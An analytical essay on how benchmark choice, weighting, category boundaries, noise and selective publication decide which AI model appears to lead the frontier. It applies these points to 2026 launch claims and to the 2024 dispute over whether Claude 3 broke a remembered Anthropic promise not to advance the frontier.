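Some voting methods are less likely than others to reorder existing systems when a new one is added. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed eight voting methods for AI benchmarks. They started with two systems from a language-understanding leaderboard of 30, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the existing order. The order changed about eight times per run on average with the Borda count, and about three times with the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by their majority wins minus their majority losses.

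The choice of voting method can decide who leads. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tasks, an AI system ranks first by average score and by Borda count, while the human baseline ranks first under the Copeland rule and two other voting rules. People could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether AI had overtaken humans on that benchmark.

### The list of benchmarks is a set of weights

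Giving every benchmark one vote weights them equally. Gordienko and colleagues point out that anyone who wants accuracy to count for more can enter its ranking several times. The same thing happens by accident when a list contains several similar benchmarks. In our example, N wins when there is one maths benchmark, but when there are three that rank the models in the same order, B beats both A and N by three votes to two.

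Rofin and colleagues ran into this when they compared seven small language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. They measured efficiency in four ways for each task: power use, running time, hours of processor use and estimated carbon emissions. These measures largely rise and fall together, but each counted as a separate vote. This unintentionally made efficiency the most important criterion, and the unweighted Borda count tended to rank the most efficient models higher. The order changed when the researchers gave performance 40% of the weight and efficiency and fairness 30% each.

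They also calculated that ten of the 22 entries on SuperGLUE could win a majority vote, or at least tie, against every rival under some choice of weights. Google's T5 could do so with equal weight on two of the question-answering tests and no weight on any other test. A developer could therefore have claimed the lead for T5 by picking those two tests after seeing the scores, without mentioning weights.

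## How do category boundaries create or remove a lead?

The claim for T5 would depend on picking two tests and ignoring the rest. Redrawing category boundaries can produce a similar result and is harder to notice, because nobody has to drop a test or change a score. A developer can usually find a lead it wants to claim by dividing capabilities finely enough, and can often remove one it wants to deny by merging categories.

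### Leads that come from counting

Suppose $k$ models are equally good, their scores in $m$ categories are independent, and there are no ties. Each model then has a $1/k$ chance of leading any one category. A given model leads at least one category with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

and leads all of them with probability $(1/k)^m$. These are the figures for five models.

| Categories | Chance of leading at least one | Chance of leading all |
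|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 89% | one in ten million |
| 20 | 99% | practically zero |

How finely the list divides capabilities can therefore determine the result before anyone tests a model. With twenty categories, each of the five models would almost certainly pass the any-dimension rule and fail the dominance rule. There is a 94% chance that all five developers could truthfully name a category in which their model is best.

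Long lists of categories also help weaker models. A model with a 10% chance of leading any given category has an 88% chance of leading at least one of twenty.

Correlated scores weaken both effects. In the extreme case, every category ranks the models identically, so one model leads everything, and each of the five has a 20% chance of being that model however long the list is. The effect is milder if two equally good models are compared and the correlation between every two categories is 0.5. By the earlier argument about dominance between contemporaries, each model then has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of leading every category and an $m/(m+1)$ chance of leading at least one. With twenty categories, these chances are 5% and 95%. If the scores were independent, the chance of leading every category would be about one in a million. The general factor therefore makes it much more likely that a model leads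 every category, but only slightly reduces its chance of leading at least one.

### Leads that come from noise

Splitting a test into categories can create leads in score that reflect chance rather than ability. Suppose two models would each solve exactly half of a very large pool of programming problems. On a test of 2,000 problems from the pool, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so luck puts a given model more than 2.6 points ahead only 5% of the time. Sorting the same 2,000 problems into 20 categories of 100 raises the standard error of the gap to about 7 points in each category. Each model's largest lead then averages about 13 points, even if the two are equally able in every category.

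A claim to lead "in at least one category" therefore needs a margin that grows with the number of categories. If each score has a standard error of $s$, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of any false lead, a sufficient margin is

$$z_{\alpha/m}\,s\sqrt{2},$$

where $z_{\alpha/m}$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/m$. For tests of 100 problems and a 5% risk, this comes to about 12 points with one category, 20 with twenty and 23 with a hundred. Sorting the 2,000 problems into categories thus raised the lead a model needs from 2.6 points to 20. The real figures would be somewhat smaller, because two models that take the same test tend to fail on the same problems.

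The margin required to declare a lead doesn't have to grow with the number of rivals if somebody names the model before the results are known, because a model that isn't really ahead would then have to beat every rival by that margin to be declared the leader. But companies announce leads after seeing the results, and the public mostly hears from the company whose model got a lucky score.

A lead in a narrow category can still be real. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covers AA-3D, a leaderboard built on 55 tasks of making interactive 3D scenes. Fable scored 1,271 (95% interval 1,246 to 1,297), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 1,204 (1,176 to 1,232). If the errors are independent, luck would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 tries, so the lead would probably not be luck even if someone had picked it from a hundred such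 leaderboards. Whether being best at 3D scenes advances the frontier is a separate question that more testing cannot settle.

### Splitting and merging the same scores

In the example with models A, B and N, N averages 65.7 across coding, maths and computer use, one point behind A. Suppose someone divides coding into writing new programs, fixing bugs and reviewing other people's code, and each model gets its old coding score in all three. The equal-weight average over the five categories is then 68.2 for N and 68 for A, so N leads. No model has improved, but coding's share of the weight has risen from one third to three fifths.

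Dividing computer use into two categories would also have put N ahead of A, with 63 against 62.5. B's developer could respond by dividing maths into algebra, geometry and statistics, which would put B first with 74 against A's 72.

An index can limit the effect of splitting a category by fixing the category's weight, however many parts it has. If coding keeps a third of the weight and each of its three parts gets a ninth, A stays ahead. Artificial Analysis does this in its Intelligence Index, where the coding benchmarks share a fixed 25% of the weight. The ranking can still depend on the designers' decisions to use four categories and to make coding one of them.

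For the rules without weights, the effect of splitting a category depends on the number of rivals. If a category's score is the average of its parts, a model that leads its only rival in the category must still lead on at least one part after the split, because a model that tied or trailed on every part couldn't have the higher average.

Splitting a category can remove a newcomer's lead over several rivals. Suppose the newcomer scores 60 on each of two skills, while one specialist scores 100 and 0 and another scores 0 and 100. The newcomer leads if people average the two skills into one category, but a specialist beats it on each skill if they report the skills separately.

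Splitting a category can make dominance harder to achieve but never easier. A model that is at least as good as its rival on every part is also at least as good on the average, but a model can be at least as good on the average and still be worse on one part. Splitting can therefore put a model on the Pareto frontier but never take one off it. More categories help both those who want a new model to fail the dominance rule and those who want it to pass the non-dominance rule.

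### Separate indices for separate fields

Some organisations publish a separate index for each field, so a lead in maths, for example, can be measured. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For maths and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks in that field. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well at other things. These scales can't show whether maths is advancing faster than software, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

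A lead on one of these scales may rest on only two benchmarks, because Epoch AI gives a model a value for a field once it has scores between 5% and 95% on two. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the model's results with replacement. With two results, half of the resamples contain only one of the benchmarks, so the interval will be wide if the two results imply different levels of capability. Quoting the central value without the interval hides this uncertainty.

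The cyber index had to be built differently because the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the whole scale.

Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* and its sister indices cover fields that are closer to professions. The *Engineering Index* gives 30% of the weight to engineering knowledge, 20% each to science and reasoning, and 15% each to agentic coding and agentic knowledge work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 73, and the next two entries, both at 70, are the same model at lower effort settings.

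Fable 5.2 also ranks first of 74 on the general Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. All seven benchmarks in the Engineering Index also appear, in some version, among the nine in the general index, so the engineering ranking is largely the general one with different weights and two benchmarks missing. A company could claim leads in a dozen professions by selecting and reweighting results from one set of tests.

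### "The best model for..."

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each claimed leads in particular fields between September and November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* present their benchmarks in tables. Google's claim comes from Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and Newsroom America reported the claim for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

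| Model | Claim | Benchmarks offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Best for computer use | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra | Best for software engineering | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, two scores from FrontierCode 1.1, an internal test, a coding index |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | State of the art in cybersecurity and long tasks | A table with 17 rows |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | "A new bar" in coding and the sciences | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, protein design |
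| GPT-6.2 Astra | Best in the world for scientists | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Vals Science Index |

On software engineering, it would have been fairer to say that GPT-6 Astra is roughly level with the best models. It comes first on three of the six coding rows in OpenAI's own table, but one of those is OpenAI's internal test and the lead on another is 0.3 points. On the other three rows, it trails a Claude model by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

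GPT-6 Astra leads all three computer-use rows, but none of them includes a score for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest Fable model. A developer can therefore gain a lead by choosing tests for which its strongest rival has no score.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model. The only general index in OpenAI's table, from Artificial Analysis, ranked it fourth, behind three Claude models. It scored 61.2, and the best Claude model scored 65.7. Epoch AI's general index ranked it first, so whether the claim holds depends on which index is used.

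Gemini 4 Carbon's lead depends heavily on which company chose the benchmarks. Carbon had the highest score in 15 of the 17 rows (88%) of Google's table, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic published a table for Claude Fable 5.2 that includes Carbon's scores on seven benchmarks. Carbon beats the three older rivals in that table on three of the seven (43%), and on one of those three by only 0.3 points. This comparison excludes Fable 5.2, which didn't exist when Google made its claim. Part of the difference between the tables may come from test conditions, since Anthropic lists Carbon's FrontierCode result at medium effort.

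Anthropic and OpenAI claimed the lead in the sciences eight days apart, and both cited Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on it. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, which would put the new model at about 73.6%, just below Fable 5.2. But Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, which would put the new model at about 77.1%. OpenAI's claim to a new high fits only the second figure, so even on a shared benchmark, the order of the two models depends on which GPT-6 Astra score is used as the baseline.

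The choice of scoring method can also change which model leads. On the business projects in AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on Elo ratings. Anthropic publishes both results, though it didn't have to. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also claims a new bar in finance, but the product page's benchmark table has no row labelled finance.

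### Trying many times and publishing once

Publishing only favourable results can create an apparent lead even when the categories are sensible. Suppose a company runs 40 benchmarks on a model that is as good as its rival. The model will score higher on about 20 of them, and the company can publish a table that shows only ten of those wins.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented a version of this on Chatbot Arena, the voting-based leaderboard whose data Shan and colleagues analysed. Some companies entered many unreleased versions of a model under disguised names, compared their scores, and published only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, plus 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic labs.

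Taking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates ability. If $\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ equally good versions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_i\big],$$

because the maximum picks out whichever version was luckiest. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

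LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and wrote that this boost shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It rejected the charge of favouritism because its policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed.

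LMArena is right that the intervals overlap, but that doesn't rebut the argument that companies can pick versions that scored high by chance. Those intervals imply a standard error of roughly 10 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes corrected it. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for scores based on more votes.

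LMArena has a better case against the paper's simulated gains. It objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary, and that they chose this figure arbitrarily. The paper also describes the gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

More votes don't remove the other part of the advantage. If the versions really differ, the company ends up with the one Arena voters like best and keeps that lead. LMArena considers this a good thing because, in its view, a benchmark should help people find the best model. But Singh and colleagues note that the final candidates for a release often excel at different tasks. A company that picks by Arena score may give up some ability elsewhere, in which case its lead on Arena is real but doesn't show that its models have become more capable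 overall.

Companies can also train models to do well on a particular benchmark. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to human votes. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about Arena, but it still shows that training can produce a large gain in one category with little improvement outside it.

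Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and their arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

### The same freedom used for denial

A company that has promised not to advance the frontier, or that wants to avoid attention from regulators, has the opposite motive and can merge categories to remove a lead. In the A, B and N example, N leads in coding and computer use. Merging coding and maths into "technical reasoning" removes the coding lead, because N scores 71 in the merged category and both rivals score 75. Merging maths with computer use instead removes the computer-use lead. Either merger leaves N with one lead, which its developer can call narrow. Reporting only the overall average, on which N trails A, removes both leads.

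OpenAI could have used its September table to play down GPT-6 Astra almost as easily as to promote it. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and well below Claude Fable 5.1. A spokesperson who cited only that row could have said that the model had barely improved and that a competitor was still ahead.

In the same table, OpenAI reports a test of whether models can write working attacks on software flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39.0%. OpenAI announced that the model had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. The example shows that a general index can change by only a third of a point when a dangerous skill improves greatly. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 didn't advance the frontier also relied on a single index, and no single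 index can rule out a lead in one category.

It is sometimes fair to dismiss a lead as narrow. Building 3D scenes is a narrow skill, and few people would say that a company broke a promise by being best at it. But writing software exploits is also a narrow skill. A skill's share of the capability table has no bearing on how much harm it can do, so a company that calls its lead narrow still has to explain why the lead is unimportant.

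One simple check is to hold a company to the categories in its own advertising. If it sells a model as the best for coding, it has accepted that coding counts, and it can't call coding too narrow when somebody asks about a promise not to advance the frontier. This check doesn't require agreement on the right list of categories, and it would have been useful in the arguments over Claude 3.

### Remedies

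The most direct remedy is to choose the categories before anyone knows the scores, as medical researchers do when they register the outcome a drug trial will measure. An outside body should choose them, because a developer can still guess where its next model will be strong. The results should include every chosen category, and a model shouldn't count as leading in a category where its main rivals have no score.

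Singh and colleagues propose something similar for leaderboards, which would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for instance at three. LMArena planned a weaker measure. It would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would not get the label, although at the noise level above, the best of ten identical versions would score about 15 points too high.

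Fixed lists of benchmarks go out of date. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so no later model can show much of a lead on any of them. Whoever chooses the replacements can again create or remove a lead by that choice, unless the rules for replacement are also fixed.

Another way to set the boundaries is to group benchmarks that rank models similarly. This would stop anyone from counting five similar coding tests as five categories. But in Epoch AI's data, benchmarks in the same category rank models only slightly more similarly than benchmarks in different categories, so the data provide little basis for boundaries. A strict grouping might produce one large category and a small one for whatever separates Claude models from the rest.

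Groups based on correlations would also depend on which models were included in the calculation. Past correlation is a poor reason to merge a dangerous skill with a harmless one. If hacking scores have always risen with ordinary programming scores, the two skills will share a category, and the first model to excel at hacking alone will look unremarkable.

Categories based on routes to harm have a justification that doesn't depend on who is ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has separate categories for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. With so few categories, leads that arise by chance are less of a worry.

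Public comparisons are currently poorest in harm-based categories. In Anthropic's table, the rows for rediscovering known software flaws and for designing proteins have no scores from other companies. On CyScenarioBench, another security test, each company's scores come from its own set of tasks. In all three rows, the figure in the Fable 5.2 column is for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only approved customers can use. Identifying a leader in these categories would require a shared set of tests, probably run by someone other than the developers.

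Another protection, from voting theory, is to use a rule that ignores duplicates. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, and proposed that adding or removing clones should never change the outcome for the other candidates. On a leaderboard, the candidates are models and the voters are benchmarks, so his condition protects against near-copies of a model. Average rank fails this condition because adding two slightly weaker versions of A would make N lose the lead, as adding two models did in the earlier example. Under pairwise majority, N would still beat every other model.

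To handle near-copies of a benchmark, a rule also needs to give the same result when the same category is entered twice. The any-dimension, dominance and non-dominance rules do this for exact copies, because the second copy has the same scores as the first. Equal-weight averages and majority votes don't, because they count the category twice. In practice, duplicates are rarely exact. Two coding tests with different questions give a model two chances at a lucky lead, so near-copies can change the result under the any-dimension rule too. Someone still has to decide when two tests are similar enough to count as one.

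An agreed range of weights limits how much weight a category can gain from being split, even if the parties haven't settled how to split it. Dividing coding into three parts with equal scores has the same effect as raising its weight to 60%. If the parties have agreed that coding gets between 40% and 60%, dividing it further can't raise its weight above 60%. A model that leads at every weight in that range keeps its lead however many parts coding has, as long as the parts still average to the same coding score.

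## Did Claude 3 advance the frontier in 2024?

Nobody had agreed on categories or weights for measuring the frontier when Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. The release set off an argument on internet forums over whether the company had broken a promise not to push the frontier. Both sides had access to much the same scores, but they compared Claude 3 with different versions of GPT-4 and disagreed about what the promise had been.

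### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Nobody in the dispute produced a public document containing the promise, and one of the harshest critics conceded that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never made it publicly. The evidence is mostly what people remembered from private conversations.

The best-known account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, a conversation with Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His account is first-hand, but his original post survives only in quotations, and people discussing it at the time didn't know when the conversation had taken place.

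The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave another first-hand account in the discussion under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a forum post about the launch. He described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public access only to second-best ones and wait for somebody else to release better ones before catching up. Gwern wrote this more than a year after the conversation, and after Moskovitz had given his account, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

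The main testimony on the other side comes from an Anthropic employee who had tried to work out the company's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. In later discussions, the employee described what staff used to say as general thoughts about strategy, never commitments, and blamed the confusion on honest miscommunication. This is first-hand evidence of what one person heard, but the employee joined in 2023 and wasn't describing either of Amodei's conversations. According to a footnote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)".

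Amodei's public remarks don't settle the matter. In one podcast he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In another he talked about what the company had done "to stay on the frontier". Neither remark rules out being slightly ahead. The accounts could all be accurate if Amodei described an intention and his listeners heard a commitment.

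The two remembered promises also differ in how much of an advance they allow. Moskovitz's version rules out only a meaningful advance, while Gwern's rules out any, because it limits Anthropic to launching second-best models. Both cover only launches, so under either one Anthropic could have trained the world's strongest model and kept it in-house. Gwern used this point to explain a leaked investor pitch, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

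Gwern also thought that Claude 2 had kept to the policy, even though for a long time it could take in more text at once than any other decent model. If text length counts as a dimension, Claude 2 would have advanced the frontier in 2023 under the any-dimension rule. Gwern was evidently judging models by something closer to overall strength, by which Claude 2 was well behind GPT-4.

### The claims and the scores

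Anthropic's launch announcement described Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and said it beat its peers on most common benchmarks. The technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), claimed "a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". Outside Anthropic, Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it a really big deal that another company had consistently beaten GPT-4 for the first time in over a year, but noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

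These are some of the scores from Anthropic's report. The Gemini column shows the better of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Best Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 35.7% | – |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 90.7% | 74.5% | 88.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61% | 52.9% | 58.5% |
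| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions, no examples given) | 74.9% | 75.2% | – |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 161 | 163 | – |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate admission) | 159 | 163 | – |

*Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that nearly all the figures in the GPT-4 column come from the original March 2023 version, which was a year old when Claude 3 came out. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and its November 2023 version, gpt-4-1106-preview, beat Opus on every benchmark where the post found scores for both. Nobody had published a GPQA score for it.

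Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to the launch announcement. It wrote that the table covered commercially available models with published evaluations, and that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo after optimising their prompts and worked examples for the tests. The older scores understate the capabilities of what OpenAI was selling by March 2024, but the newer ones may overstate them because of this optimisation.

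### What each rule says

Changing the version of GPT-4 changes the answer under three of the four rules, or at least makes it uncertain.

| Rule | Against the models in Anthropic's report | With the November 2023 GPT-4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Any-dimension | Advance | Advance only if Opus leads on a test the newer GPT-4 hadn't taken, such as GPQA |
| Dominance | No advance | No advance |
| Non-dominance | Advance | Same condition as for the any-dimension rule |
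| Index, equal weights | Advance | No advance on the shared tests |

Opus passes the any-dimension rule against the older models. Its 14.7-point lead over GPT-4 on GPQA is unlikely to be luck. The test has 198 questions, so the standard error of the gap is about 5 points. Anthropic's main benchmark table has 14 rows with scores for both models, and by the earlier formula, a lead picked from 14 rows needs to be about 13 points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. The leads of 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.1 on HellaSwag are much weaker evidence.

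Opus fails the dominance rule even against the original GPT-4. It trails on the LSAT, on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and by 0.3 points on PubMedQA without examples. On PubMedQA it also trails the two smaller Claude 3 models. Opus leads the original GPT-4 on every other benchmark in the main table, so whether it dominates GPT-4 depends on whether PubMedQA and the admission tests count as measures of capability.

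The main table has scores for both Opus and the original GPT-4 on twelve benchmarks. With equal weights, Opus averages 82.9 and GPT-4 77.2, using the results with worked examples where Anthropic gives two settings. Programming, multilingual maths and GPQA together account for 71% of that lead. On the other nine benchmarks, Opus's average is only 2.2 points higher.

Once the newer GPT-4 is included, GPQA is the main test on which Opus might still be ahead. The forum post describes a wide lead there as plausible, because the older GPT-4 was so far behind. Suppose Opus led by 8 points on GPQA and trailed by an average of 3 on the shared benchmarks. It would pass the any-dimension and non-dominance rules, but would lead an index only if GPQA had more than 27% of the weight. The post's comparison covers six benchmarks besides MMLU, so equal weights would give GPQA 14%, and Opus would come second.

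Other early evidence also favoured GPT-4 Turbo. One participant tested both models on 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times*, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Early voters on Chatbot Arena preferred Opus to the first versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo. But Opus narrowly took first place there later that month, so someone using Arena as the index would have changed their answer within weeks.

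### What the two sides disagreed about

The best-known defence of the release was that Claude 3 "does not substantially advance the LLM capabilities frontier", because apart from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it did little better than GPT-4 and worse than GPT-4's November version. This argument depends largely on excluding GPQA, since under the any-dimension rule a large lead on that test would be enough for an advance. The defender must therefore have been judging models by overall performance.

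Many critics used the opposite rule, that a model advances the frontier if it leads in even one respect. *Anthropic AI made the right call* quotes the complaint that Claude 3 was clearly better than GPT-4 in some ways. The post didn't dispute this, but defended the release by arguing that a strong competitor would draw investment away from OpenAI. In *On Claude 3.0* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned much as the critics did. He put Opus in a similar class to GPT-4 but thought it could plausibly be the best model for many practical uses. He concluded that it did advance the frontier, because it seemed to be the best for at least some purposes.

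The two sides also compared Opus with different sets of models. Anthropic used models on sale whose developers had published evaluations, and its defenders on the forum added GPT-4 Turbo. The person who made the "does not substantially advance" argument also pointed out that OpenAI had kept scaling up and would no doubt soon release something stronger. Counting unreleased models would make a promise about launches nearly impossible to check, because nobody outside OpenAI could test them.

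Some of the disagreement was about facts, and new evidence changed minds. After using Opus for a full day, the same defender found it noticeably better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematical reasoning, even though it scored lower on the relevant benchmarks. They still thought Opus hadn't *substantially* advanced the frontier, but now thought it had advanced it "at least a little". One day's use is weak evidence, but even a small advance would break Gwern's version of the promise, though not Moskovitz's.

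No one had said how large a meaningful advance was. The 15-point lead on GPQA looks large, but it is over a GPT-4 from June 2023. The overall lead over the original GPT-4 was moderate, and there may have been no overall lead over GPT-4 Turbo. The published scores therefore make a fairly weak case that Anthropic broke the promise as Moskovitz worded it. The case is stronger on Gwern's wording, because it is hard to call a model second-best when its developer presents it as the leader.

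Critics focused on that presentation. One argued that the announcement was misleading if Claude 3 didn't outperform its peers, and that if it did, Anthropic had misled those who expected it to hold back. But these aren't the only possibilities. Opus could outperform the models in Anthropic's table while trailing GPT-4 Turbo, or it could be ahead, but not meaningfully. Still, "leading the frontier of general intelligence" is a much broader claim than the footnoted table supports, so the criticism of the announcement holds up better than the criticism of the release.

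The two sides also disagreed about whether advertising counts as evidence. One critic thought nobody could hope to hold a company to its commitments without being able to rely on its public statements. Another participant mostly ignored marketing because, in their experience, it often contains claims that a company's leaders and technical staff don't believe. Advertising is poor evidence that Opus led, since it can't make a model better, but it is better evidence of how Anthropic understood its commitments. A company that felt bound to stay behind would have had little reason to boast of leading.

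### A definition nobody had seen

The same question applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that it scored 90.8% on a test of understanding charts, where the next best model scored 87.2%, and 95.2% on a test of understanding documents, where the next best scored 93.1%. It also solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but that comparison covers only Anthropic's models. The chart and document scores satisfy the any-dimension rule if the leads are large enough to count.

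One forum commenter thought it quite possible that Anthropic had an internal definition of "not meaningfully advancing the capabilities frontier" that was compatible with the Claude 3 release, but wouldn't give the company any credit for it without an explanation. This seems right, because a developer that keeps its definition private can choose the categories, the reference set and the margin after seeing the scores, and outsiders can never show that it broke its commitment.

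Another commenter guessed that Anthropic saw itself as nudging the best public performance upwards, and counted only jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as meaningful advances. Under that rule, a developer could cover the 25 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in five releases of 5 points each, taking the lead every time, without ever making a meaningful advance. To prevent this, a promise would have to limit the total advance over a period, such as a year, as well as the size of each step.

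There may have been no such definition. A third commenter said they had asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly answered that it didn't, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If this second-hand report is accurate, Anthropic agreed with its critics that Claude 3 was an advance, though it disagreed with them about the promise. Many of its defenders had argued that the model wasn't much of an advance.

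### What has changed since

The policy Anthropic put in writing, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, linked safeguards to absolute levels of dangerous capability, regardless of which company was ahead. As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy also specified that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one.

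Some participants in the 2024 dispute read this policy as allowing Anthropic to have the most capable model, as long as its safeguards kept pace with the risks. One critic had read it as compatible with staying at or behind the frontier, and said Anthropic should have announced any change of position. The text fits both readings because it limits how dangerous a model may be, which doesn't determine whether that model may be the most capable.

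On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that total risk depends on what several developers do, and that if the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic also wrote in its announcement of the change (2026) that fixed capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high.

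The new policy makes one commitment that depends on rank, and it defines what counts as being in the lead. The commitment applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

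This definition avoids several of the problems in the Claude 3 dispute. It uses one capability, so nobody has to choose weights, and being best at graduate-level science wouldn't trigger it. It covers both development and release, and it counts models that competitors are about to build. But counting those models makes the definition hard to apply, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased work. If the evidence is unclear, the commitment doesn't apply, even if Anthropic is far ahead. The policy also doesn't define "significant lead", just as "meaningfully" was left undefined in 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

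By late 2026, Anthropic was openly competing for first place. It advertised Claude Fable 5.2 as setting new standards, and Amodei defended the advantages of leading while granting that it speeds up the field. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. The pause restricts launches, as both remembered promises did, and doesn't by itself limit what the company trains or uses internally. Unlike those promises, it is public, and outsiders can check it without deciding which model is best, although they still need to know which models count as advanced.

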